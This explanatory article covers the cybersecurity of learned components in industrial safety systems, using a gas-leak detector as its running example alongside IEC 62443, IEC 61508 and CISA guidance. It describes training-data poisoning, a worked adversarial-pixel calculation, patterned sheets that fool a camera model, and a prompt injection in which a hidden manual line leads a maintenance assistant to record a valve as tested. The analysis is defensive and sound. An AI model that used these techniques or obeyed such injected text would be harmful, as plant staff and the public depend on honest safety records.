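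Images should leave the safety zone by a one-way path. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate recommend pushing data out of the plant network so that an AI system outside it doesn't need permanent access. They also warn that collecting operational data in one place creates a risk, because an attacker can use the data to plan a more precise attack.

If the model only alerts operators and the plant takes no credit for the alerts, the inference device can move to an ordinary control zone and receive copies of the images. The zone boundary then protects the conventional trip from a compromised model. Shared equipment weakens this protection, for example if technicians use one laptop to load both the model and the shutdown logic. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, covers such cases in the second edition of its security risk assessment, which assesses plants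 whose controllers or programming devices serve both normal operation and safety (*NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised*, 2024).

### Where existing requirements help against attacks

ISAGCA's guest post *AI and Machine Learning in Automation* lists poisoned data, stolen models and crafted inputs among the threats to industrial AI, but does not match them to specific requirements. CENELEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a draft European amendment to Part 4-2, makes this matching easier because it adds acceptance criteria to each requirement.

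| Attack | Requirement that helps | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Access control and integrity checks on recordings | Labels that were false before anyone signed them |
| Manipulated inputs | Authenticated camera links and input validation | A real scene arranged to mislead the model |
| Tampered model file | Signature checks in storage, at updates and at start-up | Parameters that were poor when the supplier signed them |
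| Prompt injection | Limits on what the AI system's account can do | Harmful text that the model treats as an instruction |

An attacker can **poison the training data** so that the model learns a wrong rule. Suppose an attacker takes 20 of the 1,000 recorded leaks in a library, edits a blue tarpaulin into them and relabels them as steam. The model may learn that a tarpaulin means no leak. If none of the 748 test leaks has a tarpaulin in view, the model can still detect them all. It could then miss a leak a year later, when somebody hangs a tarpaulin in the hall for an innocent reason.

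Integrity checks would reveal the edits if the manufacturer had signed each recording when it was made. They would not help if the attacker worked for the company that labels the recordings, because the signature would then cover the false labels. For controlled releases, the manufacturer can compare the labels with a separate log of when engineers opened the gas valve.

**Manipulated inputs.** An attacker can design inputs that make a model give wrong answers without tampering with the model itself. Ordinary tests reveal little about this weakness, as a simple detector illustrates. Suppose the detector multiplies each of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 by 480 image by a weight of plus or minus 0.00001, adds up the results, and raises the alarm at a score of 1 or more. An image of a leak scores 1.5.

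If camera noise randomly raises or lowers every pixel by one grey level, the score typically changes by about 0.0055, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, the changes all add up:

307,200 × 0.00001 = 3.07

The score falls to −1.57 and the detector misses the leak, although no pixel changes by more than one shade out of 256. Neural networks are more complicated, but they can have the same weakness.

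To change individual pixels, the attacker has to intercept images between the camera and the model. From SL 2, the CENELEC draft requires components to verify that received information is authentic, which makes this much harder. Input validation helps less, because the altered image would probably pass. The draft describes checks on the syntax, length and meaning of inputs, such as whether values fall within the permitted range, and the altered image has the right size and only pixel values between 0 and 255.

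Neither requirement helps if the attacker changes the scene instead, because the images are still authentic. For example, an attacker could hang up a patterned sheet that makes the model mistake gas for steam. Keeping the model confidential offers some indirect protection, because an attacker with a stolen copy can test thousands of patterns before entering the plant.

The draft also includes security tests such as fuzzing, in which testers send a product large numbers of unusual inputs. The product fails if it crashes, restarts or loses its specified minimum functionality. A missed leak would count as a failure only if the supplier had included leak detection in that minimum functionality.

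Existing requirements cover tampering with model files better than they cover other attacks on learned components. At SL 1, the draft requires integrity checks on stored software, configuration and other information that needs protection. From SL 2, a component must also check where the information came from, and from SL 3 it must automatically report an attempted change. The origin check matters because an attacker who alters a file can also recalculate a simple checksum.

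The supplier decides which information needs these checks and has to justify any exclusions. For the leak detector, the list should cover the alarm threshold and the image settings as well as the parameters. Doubling the threshold would make the simple detector miss the leak that scored 1.5, even with its weights unchanged.

In a **prompt injection** attack, a language model follows instructions contained in text it reads. The leak detector reads no text, so it isn't exposed. A maintenance assistant might be, if a supplier's manual contained a hidden instruction to record a shutdown valve as tested.

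The CENELEC draft does not mention AI, but it describes the problem well when it states that one purpose of input validation is to prevent a component from mistaking data for instructions. A program can usually separate the two by syntax when the component is a database, but a language model receives both as ordinary sentences, so checks on length and permitted characters achieve little. It is more effective to restrict what the assistant can do, for instance by letting it propose a maintenance record that only a technician can approve. The draft retains the rules on enforcing authorisations but deletes a general constraint on least privilege. This principle, which is to give each user only the access they need, is especially useful for AI agents.

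If an attack stops a component from working normally, the draft of Part 4-2 also requires its outputs to go to a predetermined state: unpowered, held at the last good value, or fixed at a preset value. Holding the last value would be dangerous for the leak detector, because it would keep reporting "no leak". A preset alarm would be safer, although an attacker could then stop the compressor at will. Both options depend on the device detecting the problem, but a model misled by a patterned sheet appears to be working normally.

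### Revisions that do not yet name AI

Belliardi's May 2026 slides list 11 parts of the 62443 series in preparation, most of them developed in liaison with ISA99. None has AI in its title. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), a specification on connected industrial devices, says the drafting committee is revising parts of the series for emerging technologies, but its example is the industrial internet of things. ISA99's newest addition, the technical report ISA-TR62443-2-2, helps plant owners manage security in daily operation. Judging by ISA's announcement, it is not specifically about AI either.

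ISA's position paper nevertheless recommends the series as a framework for AI. This is reasonable for access control, updates and network boundaries, but the series has no counterpart to ISO/IEC TR 5469. In Belliardi's personal view, standards for the cybersecurity of AI-based manufacturing are both more urgent and further behind than standards for its functional safety.

The European amendment to Part 4-2 would change a lot, though not this. Its contents list, abbreviations and requirements on system integrity do not mention AI. CENELEC wrote it to match the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. The main changes are:

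- Each requirement gains criteria for when it applies, what evidence an evaluator should see and what counts as a pass.
- A full evaluation method becomes part of the standard, together with graded sets of security tests.
- Separate chapters for software applications, embedded devices, host devices and network devices disappear.
- An annex links the requirements to threats and to the Act's own requirements.

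The threats in that annex include tampering with data that a product stores, receives or processes, but not misleading a product with authentic data. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows it will have a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the Act. Buyers could easily misread that presumption as evidence that a learned detector resists deception.

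Comments on the draft closed on 5 June 2026, and the catalogue entry gives August 2027 as the publication date. A companion draft for Part 4-1, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/prAA:2026* (2026), adds risk management to secure development. A supplier could use that process to consider poisoned data and manipulated inputs, but would have to identify those threats itself.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

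Government agencies have been more specific. On 3 December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Owners should learn how AI can fail, train their staff and clarify who is responsible for what.
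2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** They should check whether an established technology would do the job, protect their data and question their suppliers.
3. **Establish governance and assurance frameworks.** They should include AI in their existing security audits, risk assessments and tests.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** They should keep people involved in critical decisions and plan how to bypass or replace the AI system.

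The agencies think AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They also say that AI "such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because such models can invent plausible but false information.

It is unclear how far this warning applies to the leak detector. A small image model does not invent text, but the words "such as" suggest that the warning covers more than language models. The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A detector that stops the compressor by itself goes against that advice, while the advisory design fits it much better. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies do not rule out specialised models as firmly as language models.

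The agencies describe predictive models as the typical choice for the OT network and place language models mainly in business systems, where they may work on exported data. This division would keep the maintenance assistant away from the equipment that can open or close a valve.

Their questions for suppliers would also be useful in a purchase contract for the leak detector. Owners should ask where the supplier hosts its models, whether the product works without an internet connection, and whether operators can switch off the AI features. They should also expect the supplier to report any signs it finds that the AI can give improper advice, which goes beyond the usual reporting of software vulnerabilities.

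The guidance is weaker on evidence. It tells owners to include poisoned data and adversarial inputs in their threat models and to test AI systems with simulated attacks, but it sets no pass mark for those tests. The agencies acknowledge that current international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT, and they refer readers to documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, including baseline security requirements for AI models.

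### Why a PFD does not cover an attacker

IEC 61508 leaves countermeasures against attackers to the security standards. The 2025 draft of Part 1 adds that if a security assessment identifies a reasonably foreseeable threat, protective measures are essential in all relevant lifecycle phases.

This division works fairly well for a valve. Its PFD describes random wear, and security measures keep intruders away from its controller. The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate for a learned detector, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure just by changing the detector's input.

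The leak detector's failure budget allows the model to miss up to one leak in 250, averaged over leaks like those in the tests. If the model misses leaks only when steam fills a particular corner of the hall, it will rarely miss an accidental one. But an attacker who knows about this weakness can open a steam valve before causing a leak and make the model miss it every time.

More tests do not solve this problem, because an attacker can study the finished model and choose a condition the tests left out. Simulated attacks can reveal weaknesses, but counting the failed ones does not give the probability that the next attack will fail.

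### An urgent fix to the leak detector

Suppose a researcher privately tells the manufacturer that hanging a certain patterned sheet behind the pipework makes the model classify every gas plume as steam. At 20 plants, the detector automatically stops the compressor when it detects gas. The security team wants to fix the weakness quickly, while the safety team wants to keep a model whose tests it can rely on.

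The conflict would be much smaller if the flaw were in the library that decodes images. The team could correct the code, run every stored test image through the old and new versions, and check that the model's scores were identical. Much of the evidence for the parameters would still hold. Belliardi notes that it may be impossible to patch a single component of a machine learning system, and that developers may have to retrain the model on new data. This applies in the case of the patterned sheet, because the weakness is in the parameters.

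After retraining, the ordinary modification procedure requires testing on another 748 unseen leaks. At 20 test releases per working day, this takes nearly eight weeks, so the manufacturer needs about 60 days in all. If a plant has a dangerous accidental leak once every five years on average, the chance of one in that time is about 60/1,825, or 3.3%.

The plants could keep the old model during those 60 days or install a new version after a quick test. Detecting 100 unseen leaks without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the new version's miss rate is below 2.95%. Adding the hardware's 0.006 gives a PFD of up to 0.0355, which is in the SIL 1 band instead of the required SIL 2.

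| Choice for the 60 days | Chance that one plant's detector fails to stop a leak |
|---|---|
| Old model, no attack | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Old model, with a 10% chance that the sheet hangs there throughout | About 1 in 280 |
| The same, but staff inspect the hall every day and remove the sheet | About 1 in 2,600 |
| New model after 100 tests | Up to about 1 in 860 |

Without inspections, the quickly tested model is the better choice if the chance of an attack is above about 2.6%, even at the upper limit for its miss rate. This assumes that retraining removed the weakness. A daily inspection is better than either model alone. It reduces the time the sheet can remain in place from 60 days to one, without changing the software or the evidence for SIL 2.

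The calculation is seriously limited because nobody can justify its 10% figure. ISA/IEC 62443 grades attackers by their skills and resources, not by how often they attack. The table also covers only accidental leaks. A saboteur who hangs up the sheet and then opens a valve needs only a few minutes, so the plant should also restrict access to the hall. If neither measure is practical, the owner may have to put the conventional trip back into service or stop the compressor.

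A sensible sequence for the manufacturer and the plants would be:

1. Confirm the weakness and tell all 20 plants what to look for.
2. Inspect the halls and restrict access, and record these measures in the hazard analysis.
3. Retrain the model, then test it on old leaks and on leaks with the sheet and similar patterns.
4. Run the full acceptance test on unseen leaks.
5. Sign the new version and install it in stages, with the safety assessor's agreement.

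Even the warning in step 1 involves a conflict, because security teams usually keep the details of an uncorrected weakness secret, but operators can't look for a patterned sheet unless they know about it. The manufacturer could give the details to a named person at each plant and tell the other staff simply to remove any unfamiliar object from the cameras' view.

The manufacturer could shorten step 4 to about a day by keeping 748 recorded leaks in reserve, in a store its developers can't open. It could use each reserve only once, and the emergency version would still count as one of the versions that share the year's allowance for wrongly accepting a bad model. The reserve would also be out of date if the plants had changed since the recordings.

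The CENELEC draft acknowledges that regulations can restrict updates, and lets a component download or merely announce a new version, then wait for an authorised person to install it. Security and safety teams could therefore agree to distribute the signed file immediately and install it later. The draft also recommends automatic recovery to an earlier version if an update fails. That would restore the weakness the update was meant to fix, and an attacker might deliberately interrupt the update to make this happen. The device should report the failure and let plant staff decide what to do.

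### What the coordination documents settle

Several documents tell safety and security teams to work together:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| IEC TR 63069 | Technical report from 2019; specification in preparation | Use of IEC 61508 together with IEC 62443 |
| IEC TS 63074 | Technical specification from 2023 | Security of safety-related controls on machinery |
| ISA-TR84.00.09 | Technical report, revised in 2024 | Security throughout the process-safety lifecycle |
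| IEC PAS 63325 | Withdrawn in January 2025 | Joint lifecycle requirements for safety and security |

IEC TR 63069, published as IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), gives general guidance on applying the two series together. Its contents list, reproduced by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020), includes a description of the security environment, guiding principles and recommendations for "co-engineering" across the lifecycle. About five pages explain common terms that the two fields define differently, which is useful because the differences are easy to miss. To a safety engineer, the leak detector's "integrity" means that it performs its function when needed, while a security engineer may only mean that nobody has altered the file.

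The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. A working group is preparing a technical specification with the same number, in liaison with ISA84, which Belliardi calls a challenge in itself. IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) set out joint requirements, but IEC has withdrawn it, as it automatically does with this type of document after four years.

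IEC TS 63074 covers vulnerabilities in the safety-related control systems of machinery and how attacks could affect safety functions. The scope published by BSI excludes the design of individual devices, intentional changes to hardware and the physical bypassing of safety controls. Suppose somebody wears a patterned jacket that makes a camera with a learned detection model overlook them, so the robot doesn't stop. The exclusions for hardware changes and bypassing may not apply, because the person has not touched the wiring or bypassed the camera. But the weakness is in the camera's model, and the document leaves device design to other standards. The builder of the robot cell could identify the threat under IEC TS 63074 and still have no method for showing that the camera resists it.

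Process plants have a firmer obligation, because IEC 61511 requires a security risk assessment for the safety instrumented system. *IEC 62443 Flows into IEC 61511* stresses that the assessment is mandatory, and Control Global (2017) locates the rule in clause 8.2.4 of Part 1. ISA-TR84.00.09, published as ISA's *Cybersecurity Related to the Safety Lifecycle* (2024), explains how to integrate security into the safety lifecycle, and *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* (Bassett, 2025) says it addresses every phase. The guidance covers process safety controls, alarms and interlocks as well as safety instrumented systems, so it could also apply to a learned detector that only alerts operators. An earlier description of the guidance, Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems*, adds that security measures should not compromise the performance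 of the safety equipment.

Silverajan and Zhao, in a report for the Finnish research centre VTT, conclude that functional safety and cybersecurity specialists need to cooperate, especially when identifying risks and deciding how to treat them. For the patterned sheet, that cooperation would lead to daily inspections from the first day instead of an argument about whether to install an untested model.

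However, none of the published scopes and summaries of these documents mentions learned components, and general cooperation is not enough to handle the urgent fix. Someone has to decide whether the plant can still claim SIL 2 once the weakness is known, how long inspections can substitute for a corrected model, and how many new tests a retrained version needs. The planned IEC TS 63069 could assign those decisions and require manufacturers to agree on an emergency procedure with their assessors before the product enters service. It could do this even before there is a reliable defence against manipulated inputs.
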